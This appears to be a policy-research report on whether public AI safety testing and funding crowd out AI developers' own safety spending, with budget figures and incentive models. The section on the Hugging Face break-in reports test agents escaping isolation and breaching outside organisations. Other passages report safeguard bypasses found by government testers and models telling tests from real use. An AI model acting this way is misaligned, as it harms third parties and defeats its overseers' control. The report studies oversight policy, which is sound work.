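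Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, told advisers to the centre's parent agency that the administration wants to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027. In mid-November 2026 the Senate's spending bill was still a committee draft. IFP estimates that the centre needs $26 million for a minimal version of its assigned work and $84 million for all of it.

Some of this money goes to work that has little to do with safety. NIST (2026), the centre's parent agency, lists five focus areas for it. Three are encouraging AI use in the US economy, promoting American AI abroad and tracking competition with China.

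Five large developers have agreed to let the centre test their models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and MeriTalk reports that the centre had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers may hand over versions with weakened safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). This lets testers see what a model could do if someone got past its safeguards.

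The centre has struggled to use this access. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September. Unpublished tests can still help the developer whose model the centre examined, but other developers and customers can't learn from them.

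Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints, a power that the other two lack. The law also requires developers of the most capable models to run their own evaluations. In 2025 the office invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help it assess dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It doesn't seem to publish a separate budget for evaluation, so its spending is hard to compare with the British and American figures.

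### What can we know about developers' spending?

No frontier developer seems to publish its safety spending separately, so any total for the industry is an estimate, and small changes in the assumptions can change it enormously. If the large developers together employ between 100 and 500 safety researchers, at a full cost of $500,000 to $2 million each, they spend between $50 million and $1 billion on staff, before any computing costs. A total is not worth using unless it comes with a list of companies, a definition of safety work and a method.

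Investment totals in news reports need checking. The summary at the top of TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* puts the investment in a new British biosecurity laboratory at £200 million. But according to the article itself, the government is paying £100 million and developers are offering another £200 million in credits for free use of their models.

Specific promises are easier to trace, but they may not lead to spending. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its team working on the control of superhuman AI a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the team's departing leader, Jan Leike, who complained that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products".

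AI companies usually disclose their grants to outside researchers, but these grants are small. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several charities in committing more than $10 million to an AI Safety Fund. That commitment and OpenAI's contribution to The Alignment Project total less than $20 million over several years, including the charities' share. Most of the companies' safety spending must be internal, on staff and computing, which is the part they disclose least.

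### Developers that build on public work

In 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to probe another for bad behaviour. Petri is built on Inspect, the UK institute's free software, and the institute has used an early version of Petri in its own testing. This is what one would expect if publicly funded safety work and developers' own were complements. But companies build on good free software of every kind, and Anthropic might have built Petri on something else if Inspect had not existed.

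Government tests have also led developers to fix flaws in their systems. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the US centre had found two new security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, which an attacker could have combined to control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one working day. The same month, Anthropic reported that government testers had found a general way round its safeguards, and that it had redesigned part of its defences in response. Developers also cite government tests in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models.

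These cases are good evidence that public testing can get a particular flaw fixed, but weaker evidence that it increases developers' safety spending, since their own testers or hired hackers might have found the same flaws a little later. Companies also choose which findings to announce, and they look better announcing a flaw they fixed in a day than one they left unfixed. A developer may include government results in a system card mainly because customers trust them more than its own results.

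Developers' contributions to public programmes also look like crowding in. OpenAI and Anthropic are offering a British biosecurity initiative up to £200 million of credits, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). The government is putting in £165 million, so at face value the companies would add £1.21 for each public pound, a crowding-out rate of about −1.2.

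The real rate is probably much closer to zero. If running the models costs the companies half of what they charge, £200 million of credits costs them £100 million, or less if the government doesn't use them all. The companies may also hope to win a long-term customer. The laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats, which may protect the public without making the developers' own models safer.

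Reuters puts the whole government package at around £600 million. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* lists public items that add up to only £415 million, or £615 million with the companies' £200 million in credits. If the government's total includes those credits, adding them to it would count them twice.

### Has public work replaced any private work?

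The clearest case of a private tool being replaced is at METR, an independent non-profit that measures what AI models can do. METR used to run its tests on its own software, Vivaria, but has since moved to Inspect. It presumably now spends less on maintaining software. It may spend the savings on more tests, in which case its total effort has risen. A developer could make the same switch without outsiders noticing.

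OpenAI disbanded Leike's team about six months after the British and American institutes opened. Leike's own explanation, that OpenAI put products first, is much more convincing than displacement, which the timing might also suggest. Neither institute offered to do the team's work, which was long-term research on controlling systems that didn't exist yet.

Developers have also done little joint testing of each other's models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran what they called the first exercise of this kind, on models that were already public. Joint testing may be rare because government institutes now do some of this work for everyone. Felstead suggests another reason, that companies fear prosecution under US competition law if they work together, especially on unreleased models. Commercial secrecy could also discourage joint testing, even if the law were clear.

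In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposes a larger, permanent US government centre that would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. This could be an attempt to shift costs to taxpayers, but OpenAI also proposes that large developers pay for an independent audit every year, which would raise their costs. It wants the new federal rules to replace state laws on the same risks, and a single set of rules may be worth more to OpenAI than any saving on tests.

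### Hiring from the same small group

Governments and developers are competing for some of the same people. The UK AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to The Alignment Project. If the recruits from developers would otherwise have stayed and done the same work there, hiring them may not have increased the total amount of safety work, even if developers' budgets did not fall.

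But some recruits might have left anyway, perhaps because they disagreed with their employer. Others may have worked on making models more capable, in which case their move increased total safety effort. The institute's staff numbers alone can't distinguish these cases. A researcher would also need to know what each recruit did before, what they would have done otherwise and whether their old employer replaced them.

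The US centre's pay restricts how many people it can attract. IFP bases its estimates on a salary of $195,200 for each technical employee, or about $350,000 with overheads, and says senior researchers would need more than the normal federal maximum. OpenAI suggests letting the centre pay competitive salaries and bringing in company researchers temporarily. Those researchers would return to the developers with new skills, but the centre would depend on staff who might soon work for a company they had tested.

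IFP's plan for the centre would limit overlap with private work. It assigns few staff to testing models' general abilities, because companies already do this well, and focuses on risks such as biological weapons and hidden flaws in foreign models.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. METR investigated the attack and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

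Developers responded with more safety work and, for a while, less testing. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations, suspended some of its riskier training, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In September Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

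Moving 150 engineers is a large change compared with public budgets. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year per government employee, they would cost $52.5 million a year, which is five times the US centre's annual appropriation and about two thirds of the UK institute's planned budget. Anthropic's engineers presumably cost more. But some of their new work may make the product more dependable for customers without reducing the risk of a serious accident, so not all of it should be counted as safety spending.

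Pauses in training don't appear in a safety budget. A company that stops training for two weeks delays its next model and either leaves expensive equipment idle or uses it for something else. This may cost more than a year of evaluations, but a study of safety staff would not measure it.

None of this measures the effect of public provision. The British government announced its additional £120 million a few months after the break-in, but the same incidents had alarmed ministers, company boards and customers. Public and private effort could therefore have risen together without any crowding in.

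Events in the United States could suggest that public safety work replaces private work. The US centre stopped publishing while developers were promising to let in more outside evaluators, as we would expect if companies were filling a gap left by the state. But the incidents explain the promises at least as well. Private testing could also give politicians a reason to spend less. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing would have if companies hired evaluators themselves.

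Developers can't easily leave the security of their own test systems to the state. OpenAI has to do this work whatever tools the government publishes, and it faces lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation if it fails. Its response to the break-in is therefore poor evidence of what a developer would do if the state took over a test for a danger that mainly threatened outsiders.

### Testers with days instead of weeks

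Outside testers have too little time and equipment to replace much of what developers do. Some told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they now get days instead of weeks to examine a model before its release. Several groups may have to share one connection to the model with a usage limit, so they can't run large tests before the deadline.

Difficult tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test based on undisclosed software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. A test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, or up to a fifth of the US centre's annual funding.

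Public money could pay for more computing and better tests, but it can't buy access that a developer refuses to give. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on companies' "good side" because access is voluntary. The UK institute says it has priority access to top models, so it may have better access than the testers Axios interviewed. But Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September 2026 the White House wanted US officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute could test them. By October the administration had withdrawn its request that developers not share unreleased models with the institute, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

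The shortage probably keeps public funding from replacing much of developers' own safety investment for now. If developers have cut back at all, they have more likely cut back on writing evaluation tools than on running tests.

### What would a real estimate need?

No published study seems to have estimated how public AI safety provision affects developers' spending. For research in general, the UK government department DSIT says that each pound of public R&D leads to an average of £2 of private R&D in the long run, which would be a crowding-out rate of −2. At that rate, the UK institute's £60 million would lead companies to spend an additional £120 million a year. But the figure is an average across all public research, much of which helps companies develop products, so it is weak evidence about the effect of publicly funded testing for rare disasters.

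A useful study would need developers' records of staff hours, computing and outside contracts for each type of safety work, with the same definitions used at every company. It would also need the number of faults developers found and repaired, because spending can fall while useful effort rises. The records should begin before developers first heard about a public programme, or the study could miss work they had already postponed. Companies might share such data with an auditor or statistics office that published only combined results.

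With those records, a researcher could compare types of work within each company. Suppose the state begins offering 60 hours of tests for biological dangers per model, but no tests of whether a model can manipulate people. Suppose also that an incident in the same year makes developers more cautious about everything.

| A developer's own testing hours per model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
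| Biological dangers, with new public tests | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Manipulation, without public tests | 100 | 140 | +40 |
| Total | 200 | 230 | +30 |

If biological testing had grown as much as manipulation testing without the public tests, it would have reached 140 hours. The public tests would then have displaced 50 hours, a crowding-out rate of 0.83, even though the 30-hour rise in the total looks like crowding in.

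This comparison can go wrong if the developer moves staff between the two types of testing. Suppose 20 of the 40 additional hours on manipulation came from people who no longer had to test for biological dangers. Without the public tests, each type would have reached 120 hours, so the public tests reduced the developer's own biological testing by 30 hours. But they reduced its total testing by only 10 hours, from 240 to 230, so the overall rate is 0.17. The researcher therefore needs to know where the freed staff went.

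Researchers might also compare developers' internal testing of models finished before, during and after the interruption in British access. But the interruption was probably too short to affect any developer's budget, and OpenAI was already pausing some of its work because of safety incidents.

A lottery would give cleaner evidence. A government team that can't test every qualifying model could choose among them at random, and a researcher could then compare how much developers test the chosen models and the rest. The main problem is that there are few developers. Suppose six companies each release four models in a year, and the team tests half of the 24. If internal testing hours typically vary by 40% from one model to another, the margin of error is about 32 percentage points, too wide to detect a 20% fall. Three years of data would reduce the margin to about 18 points, though it would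 be somewhat wider because models from the same company resemble each other.

Leaving a dangerous model untested for the sake of a study would be hard to defend. The team could instead give every model a basic test and use the lottery to decide which models get a longer test. The study would then measure how developers respond to additional public testing, which a government needs to know to decide whether to expand an existing team.

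## Which designs keep private investment in place?

A government can compare forms of support by asking how each changes what a developer gains or loses from one more unit of its own safety work. A fixed payment doesn't change this, so a company that maximises profit will take the money and do no more safety work than before. Support that grows with the developer's own work makes further work more attractive, while free help for the least prepared developers makes it less attractive.

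A government can attach conditions only to support it can withhold. Anyone can download free software, so the conditions below suit grants, computing time, testers' time and access to secure sites.

### Pay for safety work or for a safe result?

*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* summarises later work by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager on three policies. The state can subsidise only safety research, subsidise all spending by developers that an auditor certifies as safe enough, or penalise developers that fail the audit. All three do better than computing subsidies that developers can spend as they like. The subsidy for certified developers and the penalty can be much more effective than the research subsidy, in both cost and safety gained.

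The earlier race between two developers is a simpler model, but it shows why this could happen. Each developer has 100 units to divide between performance and safety. Without intervention, each spends 66.7 on safety, and the risk of disaster is 33.3%. The table compares a subsidy that halves the price of safety work with a standard that limits the risk to 20%. The state can either fine developers who miss the standard or give a flat payment to those who meet it.

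| | Own safety spending | Risk | Developer's expected reward, as a share of the prize | State pays each developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 66.7 | 33.3% | 0.33 | 0 |
| Half-price safety work | 56.2 | 28.1% | 0.36 | 56.2 |
| Pass mark with a fine | 80 | 20% | 0.40 | 0 |
| Pass mark with a payment | 80 | 20% | 0.43 | 3.4% of the prize |

The half-price offer lets developers cut their own safety budgets and speed up. The pass mark prevents this, and a fairly small fine is enough to enforce it. If both developers are racing, a developer that complies alone reduces its expected reward from 0.33 to 0.30 of the prize, so a fine of 3.4% of the prize outweighs the loss. Once both comply, neither pays the fine and both are better off than before. *Roles for third parties* gives this as a reason developers might accept penalties, and even prefer severe ones if nothing less would restrain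 their rivals.

A payment of the same size has the same effect on behaviour but costs the state money. In this example, the payment is cheaper than half-price safety work only if the prize is worth less than about 16 times a developer's budget.

These results depend on reliable audits. If auditors catch only half of violations, the fine has to be twice as large. NASA's programme for new cargo spacecraft, which helped new entrants such as SpaceX become central to the commercial space industry, could pay for results because officials could check whether a company had completed each agreed stage. Nobody can yet measure the risk of an AI disaster with similar confidence. The policy also doesn't reward developers for exceeding the pass mark.

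A government that simply subsidizes the more careful developer may make matters worse. Jensen and colleagues find that helping a developer that is only slightly more concerned about safety than its rival often reduces safety overall. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the same work, explains that the rival may take more risks to catch up. It also concludes that discounts for passing a safety audit are probably much better than price changes alone. The auditor has to judge how safe a developer will be after it receives the subsidy.

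Penalties can also do harm. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which developers can slow down unsafe rivals or speed up safe ones, but doing either slows their own development. If unsafe development is twice as fast, it is the better choice for developers as a group when the chance of a setback is below 50%. Between 50% and 83%, they would do better if all were safe, but competition favours unsafe development. Penalties can help in that range, but below 50% they only slow useful progress. Rewards for safe conduct avoid this problem in several of the cases the paper studies.

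The setback in this model harms only the developer that took the risk. If it also harmed the public, society would want safe development at much lower levels of risk, and the case against penalties would be weaker.

### Subsidise only the increase

A matching grant lowers what a developer pays for its own safety work, but much of the money can go to work that companies would have done anyway, as the Norwegian and Israeli programmes showed. The state can avoid some of this waste by matching only spending above a baseline.

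The company in the earlier example has accident costs of 100 divided by the number of units of safety work it buys. At a price of 1 per unit, it buys 10 units.

| | Safety work | Company pays | State pays | Crowding-out rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 10 | 10 | 0 | – |
| Half price on every unit | 14.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0.41 |
| Half price above 10 units | 14.1 | 12.1 | 2.1 | −1 |

The company pays half price for the next unit of work under either subsidy, so it does the same amount. But the second subsidy costs the state less than a third as much as the first, and the company's own spending rises instead of falling. *Subsidizing Public Inputs* studies both kinds of subsidy for research whose results other companies can use freely, and finds that subsidies can raise such research to the efficient level.

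Setting the baseline is difficult. If officials set it at 12 in this example, the company is better off ignoring the offer and staying at 10. Basing it on the company's own recent spending creates another problem, which arose with the US research tax credit. From 1981 the credit covered 25% of spending above a company's average for the previous three years. An extra dollar of research earned 25 cents at once, but it also raised the baseline and cost the company about 8 cents of credit in each of the next three years. In 1989 Congress replaced the moving baseline with one based on fixed past years.

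A simpler option is a maintenance-of-effort rule, under which a developer receives public support only if its own safety spending doesn't fall. But the rule is weak in a growing industry. Suppose developers spent 75 last year and would have spent 105 this year. If the state provides 30, they can spend 75 again and still comply. Their spending is then 30 lower than it would have been, a crowding-out rate of 1. Requiring each developer to spend a minimum share of its research budget on safety would keep up with growth better.

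US federal aid for schools in poor areas comes with rules against using it to replace local money. The economist Nora Gordon found in 2004 that additional aid raised school spending at first, but that local governments offset most of it within about three years. AI developers would be even harder to police, because they could relabel ordinary product testing as safety work. An auditor would need a fixed definition of safety work and access to staff and computing records.

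### Charge developers for what they save

Free public tools can save developers a lot of money, which the state can recover through a levy. In the report's first example, the state spends 30, developers cut their own spending by 22.5, and total spending rises by 7.5. If the state also charges developers fixed fees totalling 22.5, the net cost to taxpayers falls from 30 to 7.5. The crowding-out rate is still 0.75, but each added unit of safety spending costs taxpayers 1 instead of 4.

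A fixed fee doesn't change the value of further safety work to a company that maximises profit. But a developer with a limited safety budget may pay the fee from that budget, as the taxed contributors did in Warr's model. The state could instead reduce the fee by 50p for each pound of verified safety spending. This would give developers the same incentive as a subsidy covering half of that spending, and the fee would fund it.

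Tsoy suggests a similar combination, in which taxes on the companies in a supply chain help pay for a subsidy to their AI supplier, which would otherwise invest too little.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies fees since 1992. It used the money to hire more reviewers, and reviews became faster. Critics worry that an agency dependent on an industry's fees will become too eager to please that industry. A fixed fee is also harder on small companies, so the FDA can waive the application fee for a small business's first drug. An AI levy could avoid both problems if it rose with the computing power a developer used for training and if the testing agency had no say over how much each developer paid.

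### Raise the standard when the tools improve

Free tools let developers meet a fixed legal safety standard while spending less. In the race above, developers spend 80 each on safety to meet the 20% risk limit. If a public tool doubles what each unit of safety spending achieves, they can meet the limit with 66.7 and put the difference into speed, leaving the risk at 20%. The regulator would have to tighten the limit to about 11% when it released the tool to keep each developer's safety spending at 80.

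Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a US advocacy group, proposes that the government set binding standards and update them on a fixed cycle. The updates would let officials account for new public tools, although a cycle of several years would be too slow for AI. The regulator could also require developers to run some tests of their own in addition to the public ones.

Strict standards can drive companies out of the market. In Tsoy's model, the AI supplier may leave if the required investment exceeds what it can earn, and its customers may stop using AI. Free tools are a good remedy. If compliance costs a small developer 10 and its expected profit before that cost is 8, it closes. A public tool that cuts the cost to 5 keeps it in business without displacing any safety work it could have afforded.

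A developer may also optimise for the test instead of for safety. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that could recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution during it. Some AI models can already tell tests from real use, though nobody designed them to. A regulator therefore needs unannounced tests and evidence from real use as well as a pass mark.

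### Insurance at a price that reflects the risk

A developer worth £2 billion might face a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does £10 billion of damage. A court could take no more than the £2 billion, so the developer would expect to lose £20 million a year. A safeguard that costs £25 million and halves the risk would save the developer only £10 million, so the developer wouldn't buy it.

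If the law required insurance for the full £10 billion, a fair premium would be £100 million. The safeguard would cut the premium by £50 million, so the developer would buy it. But if the insurer charged the same premium whatever the developer did, the safeguard would save the developer nothing, and the developer would have less incentive to buy it than with no insurance.

Owners of underground fuel tanks in the United States have to prove that they could pay to clean up a leak, and many states set up public funds to cover the cleanup costs. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) studied what happened when one state closed its fund and owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for tanks that were more likely to leak. Leaks fell by more than 20%, partly because owners replaced or closed old tanks.

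Insurers have much less experience with AI disasters than with fuel tanks. Public testing could help them price the risk, which would increase the return on a developer's own safety work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends an insurance mandate that covers only catastrophic risks. It favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together, and opposes letting a developer meet the mandate through an insurer it owns alone. Members of a mutual pay for each other's accidents, so each has reason to insist that the others do safety work. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

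Some proposals offer developers less liability in return for oversight. Ball (2025) would let developers opt in to certification by government-authorised private bodies, which would protect them from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This rewards a developer for reaching the certifier's standard, but it also removes the threat of those lawsuits, which might have pushed the developer to go further. The standard would therefore have to be high and keep rising to sustain developers' own safety investment.

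A narrower protection could encourage developers to look for faults. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes rules that can reduce or waive a company's penalty if it finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it promptly and corrects it. Serious or bad-faith cases would not qualify. Suppose a fault costs 4 to repair, and the regulator has a 30% chance of finding it and imposing a fine of 20. Leaving the fault in place would cost the developer 6 on average. If the developer had to report any fault it found and still pay the fine, finding this one would cost 24, so it would do better not to look. If the fine were waived, finding the fault would cost only the 4 for repair.

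### What should public money buy?

Public funding displaces the least private investment when it supports work that earns developers little, such as basic research into how models reason, but the state then has to cover nearly the full cost.

How much a developer gains from safety also depends on its customers. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, expects governments and businesses to buy more cautiously than consumers, who often know little about a product's risks and don't bear all of them. It also warns that misuse and loss of control are hard for governments to manage when AI companies use their models internally. Public money for testing internal systems would therefore probably displace less private investment than public money for making office software reliable.

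Car makers once struggled to sell safety. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, recounts that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 but gained no advantage over its competitors. Three years later Volvo introduced the three-point belt and let other companies use the design. A government can't rely on such generosity, so it could reasonably pay for a safety invention that everyone should copy.

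Tests that need classified knowledge are another good candidate. But according to Thurnherr and colleagues, much of the testing for biological dangers needs no security clearance, such as testing how well a model helps someone fix a failed laboratory procedure. Developers already run tests of this kind, so a public copy could displace theirs.

Independent verification displaces little private investment because a developer can't provide it for itself. A company can test its own model thoroughly and still have trouble convincing customers or a court that it reported the results honestly. If an outside check makes good results more believable, it can also make the developer's own testing more valuable.

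Developers may ignore findings that have little consequence for them, so public tests for rare disasters need to be paired with a duty to repair, a penalty or a risk-based premium.

### Government testers or private assessors?

Thurnherr and colleagues compare four ways to develop tests.

| Who develops the test | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Independence, secure handling of classified information | High cost, little help to outside testers |
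| Government with contractors | Specialist skills, possible use of classified information | High cost, difficult coordination |
| Outside groups with grants | Experimentation, repeated tests by different groups | Less quality control and public accountability |
| Developers | Expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest |

One recommendation is to choose who develops a test according to the risk and the method. When a danger is urgent and no good test exists, whoever can build one fastest should do it. When both developers and outside groups have reasons to want a favourable result, the government should play a larger part.

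The case for government testers is strongest while there are few developers. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, compares AI with cloud computing, where the US government relies on accredited private assessors because it can't check every service itself. Khan argues that with only about five frontier developers, government testers might start sooner and be more independent than private assessors. They would also work close to the classified information that some tests need. The case for private assessors will get stronger as developers release more models and use more of them internally.

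Private assessors can be flexible, but the way they earn money is a problem. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises proposals to let developers choose and pay the organisations that certify them. A strict certifier could lose business to a lenient one. Connecticut has nevertheless authorised a pilot with up to five such organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability.

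A field experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests a solution. Industrial plants there had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested assigning auditors to plants at random, paying them a fixed fee from a central pool and checking their work. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

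AI developers could pay a levy into a similar pool, and a public body could assign the assessors. Developers would still pay for the testing but could no longer choose a lenient assessor. Assessors' access to developers would need a separate rule, since it is still voluntary in the United States. In *Send Them In*, Leicht proposes that the US government secure this access for outside evaluators to investigate incidents and oversee safety practices.

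Americans for Responsible Innovation would start with government examiners and bring in accredited private assessors only when the market is strong enough to resist capture by the industry. The government would still decide whether a developer had met the standard. Starting with government examiners seems sensible for the most dangerous abilities, but waiting for a mature market before paying any private testers would be a mistake, because testers need work to develop their skills.

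### A test with a deadline

The pre-release test that OpenAI proposed in June 2026 would become compulsory once the US government's testing centre had enough staff and expertise. Developers would have to publish the findings and their response. The centre could recommend changes but not block a release. If the centre missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

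Khan points out that the requirement would therefore be weakest when the centre was busiest. The proposal came the same month as a draft House bill that implied funding of about $100 million a year, roughly ten times the centre's current appropriation. Khan expects the main difficulties to be hiring scarce experts and building secure computing facilities, since running tests takes much less computing than training a model.

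Even a centre with enough staff for the year could miss many deadlines. Suppose five developers each release four models a year. Each test occupies one team for five weeks and must be finished within six weeks of the model's submission. Two teams can just complete the 20 tests if the models arrive at regular intervals. If all five developers submit a model in the same week, the centre finishes two tests in time, and the other three models can go on sale untested.

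This also weakens the reason to make a model safe before the test. Suppose a published fault would cost a developer 50 in lost business, and a repair costs 30. A developer certain to face the test makes the repair. If the chance of a completed test is only 40%, the developer's expected loss is 20, which is less than the cost of the repair, so it leaves the fault alone. Developers could even time their submissions to coincide with their rivals'.

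The FDA's experience suggests that deadlines can cause trouble even when an agency has far more staff and can refuse approval. In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that drugs approved just before the FDA's deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs, although FDA officials disputed the analysis.

Khan suggests funding the centre according to the number of tests it has to do, or giving it a limited extension when it is late. In the example, five teams would finish every test on time but would have no model to test for more than 60% of the year. They could use that time to build new tests. With two teams, the centre would need a nine-week extension for the last model, a serious delay for a developer in a close race.

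Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a stronger system in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed testing. A developer would then have much more to gain from finding faults itself before submitting a model. But the power to block releases would also make delays at the centre more expensive, so the government would need enough testers before the rule took effect.
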